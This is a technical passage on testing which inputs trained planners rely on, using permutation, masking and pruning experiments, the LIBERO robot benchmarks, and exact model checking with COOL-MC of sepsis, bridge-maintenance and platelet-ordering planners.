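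High scores did not guarantee better results either. When Wolf added the rates of change of the three variables to the observation, these rates became the most important features for both policy networks. A2C's success rate in training rose from 12% to 32%, while that of PPO fell from 60% to 39%, probably because Wolf had tuned PPO's training settings for the original observation.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give all four agents the same states, change one variable at a time and compare their actions. If agents with different profiles responded in the same way, the scores would be misleading. If they responded differently, then their policies do differ. Repeating the SHAP calculation for a single agent with new samples, and for agents that differ only in their random seed, would also show how much the profiles vary when the method stays the same.

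## Experiments that hide, freeze or change inputs

An analyst who controls a planner's input can test the claim that the planner acts on its wear sensor. If the claim is true, the planner should act the same when it receives only the wear reading, and differently when that reading changes.

In a *sufficiency test*, the analyst keeps the few features that supposedly matter, hides or scrambles the rest, and checks whether the planner's actions and return stay roughly the same. In a *necessity test*, the analyst scrambles, freezes or replaces those few features and leaves the rest alone. The behaviour should then change as the explanation predicts.

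Features can be sufficient but not necessary, or the reverse. Rule acts normally when it receives all four features, so together they are sufficient, although only one is necessary. For Arbitrary, A is necessary because flipping it always reverses the decision, but A is not sufficient without B.

### Permutation importance

*Permutation importance* is a necessity test for one feature at a time. The analyst shuffles the values of feature j among a set of observations, leaves the other features in place, and measures how much return the planner loses:

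I_j = J(π) − J(π with feature j shuffled).

In a live run, the analyst can get the same effect by replacing the feature at each step with its value from a randomly chosen record. The feature keeps its usual range and frequencies but loses its connection with everything else. The analyst should also measure how much the action probabilities change, because the two results can disagree.

| Planner, independent world | Feature shuffled | Average change in probability of repair | Loss of reward per period |
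|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | *worn* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noisy rule | *worn* | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Schedule | *odd period* | 0.5 | 0 |
| Arbitrary | A or B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Constant, Coin | any | 0 | 0 |

Judging by reward alone, Schedule and Arbitrary seem to ignore all their inputs, but the probabilities show that they respond.

Like mutual information, both numbers shrink when a feature rarely varies. If the machine were worn in 1% of periods, shuffling would change Rule's wear reading only about 2% of the time and reduce its reward by 0.02 per period. Freezing the reading at "sound" would reduce the reward by 0.01 per period. Flipping the reading in every period would still reverse every decision, so flipping is the better test of whether the planner uses the sensor at all.

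### Redundant features and impossible inputs

Testing features one at a time can miss those that can substitute for each other. Consider a planner in the alternating world that repairs if the machine is worn *or* the period is odd. If an analyst freezes *worn* at "sound", *odd period* still triggers every repair and the reward stays at 1. If the analyst freezes *odd period* at "even" instead, *worn* still triggers them. Each feature looks unimportant when tested alone, but with both frozen, the planner never repairs and earns 0.5.

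Shuffling would reveal this planner's reliance on the wear reading, because a false reading would trigger needless repairs in half of the even periods. It would not reveal that reliance in a planner that took a majority vote among three copies of the reading, since the other two copies would always outvote the shuffled one. Thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so analysts cannot usually try every combination. A practical compromise is to group features that carry similar information and change each group together.

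Grouping features also helps to avoid impossible inputs. If an analyst shuffles only the ages in a set of medical records, a treatment planner may receive a newborn's age with an adult's weight. Training included no such patients, so the network's output for one may have little to do with its outputs for real patients. Shuffling age and weight together keeps them consistent, but the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

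Inputs that never occurred in training but could easily occur later are often the most useful to test. Atrey and colleagues' altered Atari games are an example.

In the alternating world, a worn machine in an even period is another such input. Rule repairs it and Schedule does not, so one trial can tell them apart even though their logs are identical. A second trial, with a sound machine in an odd period, also identifies the two planners that combine the features.

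| Planner | Worn machine, even period | Sound machine, odd period |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | repairs | leaves alone |
| Schedule | leaves alone | repairs |
| Repairs if both are true | leaves alone | leaves alone |
| Repairs if either is true | repairs | repairs |

Eight trials, one for each observation missing from Rule's log, would distinguish all 256 deterministic planners that share that log. (If the environment is available as a complete mathematical model, software can calculate the effect of removing or altering a feature exactly. The researchers below had to estimate it from trial runs.)

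### Agents that receive only a few image regions

Designers can build a sufficiency test into the agent. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, did this for two video-game tasks, steering a car round a random track and dodging fireballs in *Doom*. Their program cuts each screen into 529 overlapping patches. For each patch, an attention layer divides a weight of one among all the patches, and the program keeps the ten patches with the highest total weight. The small recurrent network that chooses the action receives only the positions of those ten patches, 20 numbers in all.

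Selecting the ten top-ranked inputs is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so Tang and colleagues trained the agents by evolution. A search program generated 256 variants at a time, scored each by the reward it earned over several episodes, and used the scores to generate better ones. The finished agent had 3,667 parameters, compared with about 446,000 for a PPO agent and 4.7 million for a "world model" agent, which first learns to compress the screen. It averaged 914 on the driving task, where 900 counts as solved, and 1,125 on the *Doom* task, where 750 does.

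The researchers then altered the scenery without retraining anything. The table gives average scores on the driving task.

| Agent | Original | Colours shifted | Black bars at the sides | Red blob beside the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

The ten-patch agent still scored between 934 and 1,120 in versions of *Doom* with higher walls, a new floor or floating text, while the world-model agent's score fell from 959 to 243 or less. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes suit their method because the changes do not alter the important objects.

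The recurrent network receives only the positions of ten patches, but the voting step that chooses those patches uses the whole screen, so the scenery can still affect the choice. When the researchers replaced the grass with random noise, the driving score fell to −58. An agent trained from scratch with the noise reached 577, but its ten patches still fell on the noise and never on the road.

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto, 2025) reduced the input further with an agent that divides the screen into "proto-objects", connected regions of similar colour. A driving scene has about 13. The agent selects one and passes on only the coordinates of that region's centre. With 1,406 parameters, it scored 910 on the driving task, against 889 for the patch method with the same reduced amount of training. It usually selected the smaller area of grass, whose position shows which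 way the car must turn.

The *Doom* agent selected the rightmost monster, ignored the fireballs, and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. The movement works because the monsters aim at the player's current position, so a player who keeps moving is hard to hit. The agent's score of 931 was statistically indistinguishable from the patch agent's 959. Pinto suspects that the patch agent may also rely mainly on rhythmic movement, even though some of the patches it selects contain fireballs.

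If so, both agents are close to Schedule. A recurrent network has memory, so it could keep up the rhythm without any input. Freezing the monster's coordinates would show whether it does. A version with ten regions scored 1,193 and seemed to react more to the fireballs. Restricting the input therefore sets only an upper limit on what an agent uses, and the agent may well use less.

### Masks fitted to a trained agent

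Most planners have no such restriction built in, so researchers have looked for small sufficient inputs afterwards. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, took agents that had already learned to play Atari games or drive in a simulator and froze them. They then trained a second network to produce a *mask* m, a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel of the image s. Multiplying image and mask darkens the pixels with low numbers. Training minimises

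½ ‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α ‖m‖₁,

where ⊙ is multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term penalises any change in the agent's action, and the second penalises the total amount of image that the mask keeps. Raising α shrinks the visible area until only the most important parts remain.

On nine of ten driving maps, the agent earned more reward with the masked image than with the full one, so the hidden pixels were unnecessary and perhaps harmful. The masks also gave a clue about why the car got stuck at an unfamiliar corner beside grass and a lake, where the visible area shifted from the white edge line to the scenery.

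Shi and colleagues also trained new agents that could see only the pixels a mask kept. In the racing game Enduro, these agents scored 2,755 with the learned masks, 1,741 with masks from a perturbation-based saliency map and 820 with masks from gradients. The learned masks evidently keep enough information to play the game well, but we can't infer from this how the original agent uses that information, because the new agents may use it differently.

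Darkening works poorly for hiding features that are already dark. In the repair task, multiplying a feature by zero sets it to "off". When Rule's machine is sound, *worn* is already off, so the smallest mask that preserves the decision hides everything, even though Rule is reading the sensor. The same happens to Arbitrary when A and B are both on, because hiding both leaves the decision unchanged, although hiding either one alone would reverse it. Shi and colleagues had this problem with Tennis, where the features that matter are black, and added a small value to every pixel to avoid it.

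Preserving the exact action may also be too strict. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that a mask should preserve the reward instead, because two slightly different steering angles can be equally good. The environment's reward provides no gradient for training the mask network, so they trained that network by reinforcement learning too, with a penalty for any difference in reward.

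In the driving simulator, the masks that preserved actions highlighted the white lines on both sides of the road and the yellow line in the middle. The masks that preserved reward mostly highlighted the right-hand white line. Yang and colleagues then tested whether each line was necessary by deleting one at a time and running the agent with 100 random seeds. The return hardly changed without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left white line, and fell sharply without the right one.

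Yang and colleagues then trained an agent on roads that had no yellow line. Masks fitted to preserve its actions still highlighted the yellow line, which they take as proof that such masks pick out features the agent does not use. The result doesn't prove this, because a network can respond to something it never saw in training, particularly if it resembles something it did see, and a yellow line looks a lot like a white one. The experiments are consistent with an agent whose steering shifts slightly in response to the yellow line without changing its return. In that case, one kind of mask shows which inputs affect the agent's actions, and the other shows whether that dependence helps with the task.

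### Robot arms that replay their training

Some of the clearest necessity tests come from robotics. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Researchers often test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The models learn by imitating 50 human demonstrations of each task. The standard test repeats the same tasks with the objects in almost the same places, so a model could pass by replaying a memorised movement.

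In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time: the appearance of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. Three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard test. When the objects were moved, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, and π0.5 reached 38% on its best group of tasks. Changing the task lowered success rates about as much. New wording and new object colours lowered them much less.

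The arm's movements revealed more than the scores did. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached to where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models against seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage success rates of four of them.

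| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 58.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 36.7 |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 87.9 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 90.4 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 | 73.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 76.5 |

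They also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. If two changes acted independently, the success rate under both would be the product of the two separate rates divided by the original rate. For a new camera position combined with image noise, the figures in the table would give about 47%. Success in the paired tests was consistently lower than independence would predict, so testing changes one at a time understates how badly a model may do when several things change at once.

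Rewording the instruction had one of the smallest effects on average, so Fei and colleagues tested whether this was because the models understood language well. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success barely changed on a group of tasks that involve picking out an object, and dropped substantially only on the longest tasks. Next they changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

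The models seem to largely ignore the instruction when the scene already reveals the task. The instruction is then redundant, as *worn* and *odd period* are in the alternating world. Fei and colleagues go further and describe the models as tending to ignore instructions completely. This is too strong, because rewording the instruction still lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 16 percentage points and the older OpenVLA's by 50.

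A necessity test also fails if the change never reaches the model. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. The model therefore receives the old instruction but is scored on the new goal, so it fails if it follows the instruction. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which published scores this affected. In an independent retest of π0.5, posted in an online discussion, supplying the new instruction raised success on changed tasks from 4% to 26%. That is still low, but some of the published scores of zero may be weak evidence of whether the models follow instructions.

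### Ignored or unfamiliar

A planner may fail after a feature is changed because it ignores that feature, or because it uses the feature but training did not prepare it for the new value. The success rate often cannot distinguish these explanations, and what can be inferred from it depends on whether the change requires a new action.

| The planner… | Change that leaves the right action the same | Change that calls for a new action |
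|---|---|---|
| ignores the feature | old action, succeeds | old action, fails |
| uses the feature well | old action, succeeds | new action, succeeds |
| uses it but finds the value unfamiliar | unpredictable | unpredictable, usually fails |

A model that ignores its instruction looks robust when someone rewords the instruction and incompetent when someone changes the goal. What the planner does after a change is more informative than whether it succeeds. If it ignores the changed feature, it should do exactly what it would have done without the change. A robot that reaches for the bottle's old position, or fetches the soup when the instruction names the sauce, fits this prediction. A robot whose behavior was disrupted by the change would be more likely to stall or wander.

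The direction an agent moves after an input changes can also show that it uses a feature, even when it fails. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, their agent crossed over and drove on it, which an agent that ignored lanes would not have done.

This evidence is imperfect because a network may repeat its most practised movement when its input is unfamiliar, which would look like ignoring the feature. As a control, Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the scene without moving the target, and the success of five models fell only slightly. Moving the target reduced it much more, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failures.

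Another check is to retrain the model on varied inputs. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on about 20,000 extra demonstrations that included new camera angles, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%. Unfamiliar views had evidently caused much of the original failure. The extra demonstrations did not vary the arm's starting pose, and the success rate with a changed starting pose rose only from 22% to 30%.

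### The position in late 2026

Newer models do better on both benchmarks. The best model in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged 81.1% success on a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT on the full set. It did much better than OpenVLA-OFT with moved cameras and new starting poses, but worse with reworded instructions (71.7% against 79.5%). The lower score might even mean that its actions depend more on the instructions, but we can't tell from the success rate alone.

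Singh and Kanjilal tested input use directly with their model, RageVLA. It receives a list of the objects in view, with each object's type, position and orientation, plus a summary of the main camera image, a close-up from the wrist camera and the instruction. They trained it on about 130,000 demonstrations in which software had rearranged the objects, so memorised movements would rarely have worked. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed tasks, RageVLA averaged 55%, while six earlier models averaged 11% or less.

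One experiment gave each object on the list the position and orientation of the next one, leaving the camera images unchanged, to test whether the actions followed the listed positions. Other experiments removed the list or the wrist camera's information. Each success rate below comes from 200 attempts at tasks that involve putting an object in a basket.

| Input to RageVLA | Original layout | Objects swapped |
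|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Object list removed | 96.5% | 69% |
| Wrist information removed | 94% | 78% |
| Positions shuffled within the list | 21.5% | 3% |

Removing the list from the original layout had no effect, so the model didn't need it. But the shuffled positions show that the model still used the list when it had one. Its other inputs could not correct for a false list, even though they could replace a missing one.

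Singh and Kanjilal conclude that the model follows the positions it receives. The shuffled list contradicted the images, however, and this combination was itself unfamiliar, so the drop in success alone doesn't prove that the arm went to the false positions. Recording where the gripper went would settle it. (The missing list was less of a problem, because training had occasionally left out each type of input.)

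In a second experiment, the researchers moved the target object, so the arm could succeed only by going to the new place. When they moved it 28 centimetres along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%. At 14 centimetres, π0.5 still succeeded in about 60%, which it could hardly have done just by replaying memorised movements. It apparently uses the object's position, but only within a limited range of the positions in its training data.

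At 35 centimetres, RageVLA's success rate fell to 44.5%, but in half of the attempts the object started beyond the arm's reach. It succeeded in 83% of the physically possible attempts. An analyst who doesn't check for impossible tasks may blame the planner for failing them.

Nearly all of these robot models, including RageVLA, learned by imitation, whereas the agents in the game and driving experiments learned from reward. The tests work with any training method because they require only that someone can set the inputs and record the actions. However, how often a given fault appears may well depend on the training method, so the robot results are not an estimate of how many reinforcement-learning planners ignore their inputs.

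The last column of the LIBERO-Plus table allows a limited comparison with RIPT-VLA, which is OpenVLA-OFT trained further by reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task. Its success rates stayed within three percentage points of OpenVLA-OFT's under every change, probably because memorised movements already earned nearly the full reward in the original scenes, so learning to use other inputs could add little reward. Some of Suau's maze agents, which learned entirely from reward, behaved similarly.

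## Exhaustive checking in a modelled environment

Trial runs give only estimates of a planner's performance, and they seldom include rare events. With a complete mathematical model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome of every action, software can calculate the planner's performance exactly. An analyst can then hide or alter a feature and repeat the calculation, and any difference in the result will be due to that change, not chance.

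*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name that does this. The tool connects reinforcement-learning software to Storm, a *probabilistic model checker* (a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a model).

### Building the induced Markov chain

The analyst first writes the environment as a *Markov decision process*. This is a list of states that gives, for each state s and action a, the probability T(s, a, s′) that the next state will be s′. The list leaves open which action comes next. Once a planner makes every choice, only chance remains, and the model becomes an *induced Markov chain* with transition probabilities

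P(s, s′) = T(s, π(o(s)), s′),

where o(s) is what the planner observes in state s and π(o(s)) is the action it then takes.

COOL-MC builds this chain one state at a time. It first feeds the initial state's features to the network and records the resulting action. It then looks up which states can follow that action, adds them to the chain with their probabilities, and repeats these steps for each new state until no more appear. Since it uses only the network's actions, it works with any network design.

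The induced chain leaves out every state the planner never reaches and every action it never takes, which can save a lot of memory. For a planner that avoids moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had about 119 million transitions and Storm ran out of memory, but the induced chain had 29 million and fit in memory.

### Asking a question and getting a probability

The analyst writes each question in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), a notation for statements about events over time. Its main operators are ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until"). The query P=?(◇ failed) returns the probability that a failure ever happens. The query P=?(untreated U survived) returns the probability that a patient goes untreated at every step until survival. Analysts can also set a time limit.

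To answer a question without a time limit, Storm gives each state s an unknown x_s, the probability of reaching the target from there. The value is 1 for target states and 0 for states that can never lead to the target. Every other state must satisfy

x_s = Σ P(s, s′) x_s′,

and solving these equations together gives the answer, to within the program's numerical precision.

With a time limit, the calculation proceeds step by step. In the independent world, Noisy rule leaves a worn machine alone in 10% of periods, because the machine is worn half the time and the planner misses 20% of those cases. The probability of at least one such miss in k periods is therefore x_k = 0.1 + 0.9 x_{k−1}, starting from x_0 = 0. After ten periods it is 0.651. (For planners that choose at random, each transition probability is an average over the possible actions.)

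| Planner, independent world, ten periods | Leaves a worn machine alone at least once | Repairs a sound machine at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy rule | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| Schedule | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.999 |
| Coin | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Arbitrary | 0.944 | 0.944 |

If the analyst checks only for missed repairs, Constant looks as safe as Rule. The probability is exact, but the analyst still has to choose questions that would expose a bad planner.

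In the alternating world, Rule and Schedule induce the same chain, so every question has the same answer for both. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to change what Rule and Schedule observe and rebuild the chain.

### Changing the planner and checking again

*Feature pruning* removes one input from the network. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combined it with model checking in a method called VERINTER. The method sets to zero all the weights that lead from a feature into the network's first layer, rebuilds the chain and repeats the check. If the result changes, the feature mattered for the outcome being checked.

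Pruning *worn* in the alternating world distinguishes Rule from Schedule. It has the same effect as a sensor stuck at zero, which means "sound". Rule therefore stops repairing and is certain to miss a worn machine within ten periods, while Schedule still misses none.

In Gross and Spieker's obstacle-avoidance task, pruning the feature labelled x lowered the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi task, the probability of completing two jobs stayed at 1 after the passenger's horizontal position was pruned. The test measured only the outcome, so the taxi may still have driven differently.

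*Lumping*, which Gross and colleagues also call feature abstraction, groups a feature's values together. If the feature has value i and the other features have values q, the new policy allows every action that the planner would take for any value in i's group:

τ(q, i) = the set of all π(q, k) for k in the same group as i.

Since a state may now allow several actions, Storm calculates the best and worst results of choosing among them. If an analyst lumps the two values of *worn* together for Rule, the probability of missing a worn machine within ten periods in the independent world can range from 0 to 0.999. For Constant, lumping changes nothing. In general, if only one action remains in every state of the resulting model, the planner provably ignores the differences within each group in all of those states.

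*Remapping* replaces a feature's value before the network receives it, so that τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)) for some chosen function μ. Gross and colleagues used it to present a taxi's fuel levels from 6 to 10 as level 6. Mapping every value to the same number holds the feature constant.

*Action replacement* keeps the inputs unchanged and replaces one action with another wherever the planner chooses the first. It shows how much an outcome depends on the replaced action, but not which features led the planner to choose that action.

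### A sepsis planner and the last dose

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatments include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a simulation of this treatment from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. They divided time into four-hour blocks and grouped similar patient measurements into 713 states. Three more states mark the end of treatment, for a total of 716. In each state, a planner chooses one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses, so it has 25 possible actions. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so the average return equals the probability of survival.

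In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) added an artificial starting state to the model, for a total of 717 states. Gross then checked both the model and a planner trained in it. The planner observes 47 features, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and recent doses. In each state, every feature has the average value for the patients in that cluster.

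Storm first calculated limits that apply to any policy in the model. The probability of survival is between 0.633 and 0.8751, and the probability that a patient at some point enters the worst quarter of states for organ failure is at least 0.44.

Gross then trained a network in two stages. The network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had calculated, using a list of observations and best actions. It then trained for 25,000 episodes of reinforcement learning behind a *shield*, a program that checked each action before it took effect and replaced any that was not optimal with a randomly selected optimal one. The network therefore never trained on the results of a poor treatment, and much of its behaviour probably comes from the imitation stage.

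The finished planner's survival probability is 0.8751, equal to the optimum. It gives neither fluids nor vasopressors in 32.4% of states and the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors in 20.4%. About 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving either treatment, and 54.1% receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at least once.

The gap between the best policy's 0.8751 and the worst policy's 0.633 exaggerates how much treatment decisions matter, because 0.633 is a misleading baseline. A policy does that badly only if it chooses the most harmful available treatment in every state, which takes as much knowledge as choosing the best one. Choudhary and colleagues found that a policy choosing at random achieves 0.78, the same as their estimate of the doctors' own policy. Random treatment therefore covers about 61% of the distance from the worst policy to the best.

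Random treatment does so well because Choudhary and colleagues' simulation replaces rarely used treatments. If doctors had given a treatment 20 times or fewer in a state, the simulation substitutes a random choice among the treatments they gave more often, so even a random policy gives only treatments that doctors commonly used for similar patients. Since the best fixed sequence of actions must do at least as well as random choice, observing the patient is worth at most about 0.095 to the trained planner.

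Gross also tested which features the planner used. Pruning the total fluid dose from the previous four hours reduced survival more than pruning any other feature. In a separate test that shuffled one feature at a time, this feature ranked first in 93.4% of states.

### A habit or a label?

Gross concludes that the planner may have learned to base each dose mainly on the previous one, for example by continuing it or adjusting it slightly, rather than on the state of the patient's organs. Such a planner could fail when recent doses and the patient's condition are no longer related as they were in the model.

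The benchmark's design suggests another possible explanation, which Gross does not discuss. Each patient state has one fixed set of averages, so the average fluid dose is probably different in nearly every state, if only in its later decimals, and could identify the state. A network that had memorised these doses could use them to look up the best treatment for each state. Its actions would then depend on the patient's whole condition, even though it got that information from the dose.

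This could mislead an analyst in the repair example. Suppose a planner in the independent world also receives a meter reading that is different for each of the sixteen combinations of features. If the planner read only the meter and repaired at the eight readings that occur when the machine is worn, it would act exactly like Rule. Shuffling the meter would change its decisions but shuffling *worn* would not, so the analyst might wrongly conclude that its repairs had nothing to do with wear.

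The sepsis planner could have memorised the best action in each of the 717 states, since its network has roughly 800,000 parameters and learned from a list of those actions. It matches the optimum to four decimal places. A simple rule of continuing the last dose would achieve this only if the best treatment usually did the same.

The best treatment may follow that pattern. The simulation allows only treatments that doctors often gave in each state, and doctors who have started a high dose may tend to continue it. Most of the treatments available in states with high recent doses would then be high doses, so even the optimal policy could look like a habit. The label explanation also doesn't account for the choice of feature, because many of the other 46 averages could identify a state just as well.

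Two tests that Gross does not report could help to show whether the planner follows a habit or uses the exact previous dose as a label to look up the next one. The first is to remap the previous dose by rounding it to five levels, then rebuild the chain and calculate survival again. Survival should hardly change if the planner follows a habit, but it should fall if the planner relies on labels, because many states would now share the same one. The second test is to plot the chosen dose against the previous one. A habit should produce a fairly steady rise, while a lookup table could produce an irregular scatter.

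Gross's warning about new patients applies in both cases. A real patient's previous dose would rarely match any of the memorised averages, so a planner that used the dose as a label might choose an almost arbitrary treatment.

The claim that the planner relies "almost entirely" on past doses is stronger than the ranking supports. Past doses rank first, but the ranking does not show by how much, and the other 46 features may together have a considerable effect.

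### Three bridges and a 20-year horizon

In *COOL-MC*, a bridge-maintenance study named after the tool, Gross (2026) trained a planner to maintain three bridges for 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed) and starts between 7 and 9. Every year the planner chooses an option for each bridge: do nothing (which costs 0 units), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). The bridges share a budget of 10 units, which refills every four years. For each year without a failure, the planner receives a reward of 1 minus a twelfth of the units it spends that year.

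The planner observes seven features: the three conditions, the remaining budget, the year, the year within the four-year budget cycle, and a flag for whether the starting conditions have been set. Gross trained it with PPO for 10,000 episodes, using one random seed.

The probability that at least one bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55%. The lowest possible probability in this model is 0, so the planner is not optimal for safety. The probability that some bridge reaches a critical condition (2 or lower) is 11.9%. The chain for the failure question had 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full model, and the whole check took 51 seconds.

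Gross next changed the *year* feature so that the planner always received a number from 16 to 19, as if the last budget cycle had already begun. The failure probability rose to 7.5%. The planner therefore uses the year feature, and it maintains the bridges less safely when the end appears to be near. This makes sense under the reward, because the planner is rewarded for saving money in the final years and isn't penalized for failures after year 20, but it would not suit an owner whose bridges have to last longer. Some of the increase may come from unfamiliar inputs that the test created, such as three nearly new bridges in year 16.

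By contrast, the failure probability barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%, when Gross replaced the ten possible values for the condition of bridge 1 with three. The planner received 2 for any condition from 0 to 3, 5 for 4 to 6, and 7 for 7 to 9. (The paper calls this lumping, but it is remapping by the 2022 definitions.) The planner's safety evidently doesn't depend on the exact rating of bridge 1, so the planner is unlikely to be using that number as a label for the state, though the test doesn't show that it could do without the rating altogether.

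Replacing actions produced equally small changes. When Gross substituted major maintenance for every full replacement, the failure probability stayed at 3.55%.

The probability that the budget ever runs out is about one in a million. Gross interprets this as careful spending, but it may result from how the simulator handles unaffordable actions. The planner's most common choice is minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third, which together cost 4 units. After two years of this, 2 units remain, too few to repeat it in the third year. When the planner chooses something unaffordable, the simulator substitutes the first available action in its list, which is to do nothing. The budget would then stay at 2 units until it refilled, without ever reaching zero.

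Another test fits this explanation. When Gross upgraded all minor maintenance to major, raising the cost of the most common choice from 4 units to 6, the budget still almost never ran out. A planner that actually spent 6 units a year would soon have used up its budget of 10. An exact answer to whether the budget reaches zero may therefore reveal little about whether the planner spends carefully.

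### Slopes, scales and the third bridge

Gross also calculated each feature's gradient saliency and averaged its magnitude over 22,394 reachable states. The last column below shows each average multiplied by the feature's range.

| Feature | Range | Average slope | Slope × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0–20 | 2.530 | 50.6 |
| Year within cycle | 0–3 | 2.410 | 7.2 |
| Condition of bridge 1 | 0–9 | 2.089 | 18.8 |
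| Budget | 0–10 | 1.457 | 14.6 |
| Condition of bridge 2 | 0–9 | 1.278 | 11.5 |
| Condition of bridge 3 | 0–9 | 0.882 | 7.9 |
| Starting flag | 0–1 | 0.636 | 0.6 |

The two calendar features, the year and the year within the cycle, have the largest slopes. But a slope measures the effect of a one-unit change, and one unit is a third of the range for the year within the cycle and only a twentieth for the year. If the network receives the raw numbers, as the paper's definitions suggest, adjusting for range moves the year within the cycle from second place to sixth, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of units. The adjusted figures are not true importance scores either, because slopes vary across a feature's range.

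The starting flag is a useful control because its value never changes after the first step and so cannot affect any difference between later decisions. Its average slope is still 0.636, nearly three-quarters of the slope for bridge 3's condition. This shows that a feature with no role can have a substantial slope, whereas Gross takes the flag's last place as confirmation that it plays no role.

Gross then looked at states in which only one bridge was in poor condition. When bridge 1 was the worst, its condition had the largest slope of any feature. When bridge 2 was the worst, its condition ranked third, behind bridge 1's condition and the budget. When bridge 3 was the worst, its condition ranked sixth, and the calendar features came first. Gross concludes that the planner is biased towards bridge 1 and may neglect bridge 3.

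The slopes are less clear than the ranks. When bridge 3 was the worst, its condition had a slope of 1.227, higher than its overall average of 0.882. That was also higher than the slope of 1.112 for bridge 2's condition when bridge 2 was the worst, although bridge 2's condition ranked third in those states. Bridge 3's condition ranked low partly because the other features had larger slopes when bridge 3 was the worst.

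Bridge 3 can receive a lot of maintenance even though its slope is small. The planner's most common choice, which it makes in 33.6% of states, gives bridge 3 major maintenance and the other two minor maintenance. The planner may be maintaining bridge 3 heavily on a roughly fixed schedule, largely regardless of its condition. Pruning that condition and recalculating the failure probability would test this, and a separate query for each bridge would show which one fails most often.

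One trained network is not enough to tell whether the preference for bridge 1 comes from the task or from the random seed used in training. The bridges are not identical, so the task could justify treating them somewhat differently. If networks trained from other seeds favoured bridge 2 or 3 instead, chance would be the better explanation.

### A platelet planner that uses its stock levels

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), another study named after the tool, examined a planner that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets last only about five days, so the planner has to avoid shortages without ordering so many that some go to waste. It observes eight features: the day of the week, the stock in each of five age groups, the pending order, and a flag for the stage of the day. It can order from 0 to 30 units.

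Within 200 steps, or about 100 days, the PPO-trained policy has a 2.9% probability of running out completely and a 1.1% probability of filling the store. It is again much worse than a policy that Storm calculated from the full model, which has only about a 3 in 10 billion probability of running out. The induced chain had 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model.

Unlike in the sepsis study, pruning showed that different features mattered for different outcomes. Removing the level of the freshest stock raised the probability of running out by 1,048%, to about 33%, and removing the level of the next freshest raised it by 883%, to about 28%. Removing the level of the oldest stock had the largest effect on overfilling the store, making it 37% more likely. The planner evidently uses stock levels to control its stock, so it is less likely than Constant or Coin to be choosing actions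 regardless of the situation.

Surprisingly, the largest change was that the planner ran out of stock more often. Pruning sets its input for the freshest stock level to zero, which should make a sensible planner order more. The planner may have tried to order more than the store could hold. If the software then substituted the first available action, as it does in the bridge study, the order would have been zero. Pruning can change the outcome through such details of the model as well as through the planner's decisions.

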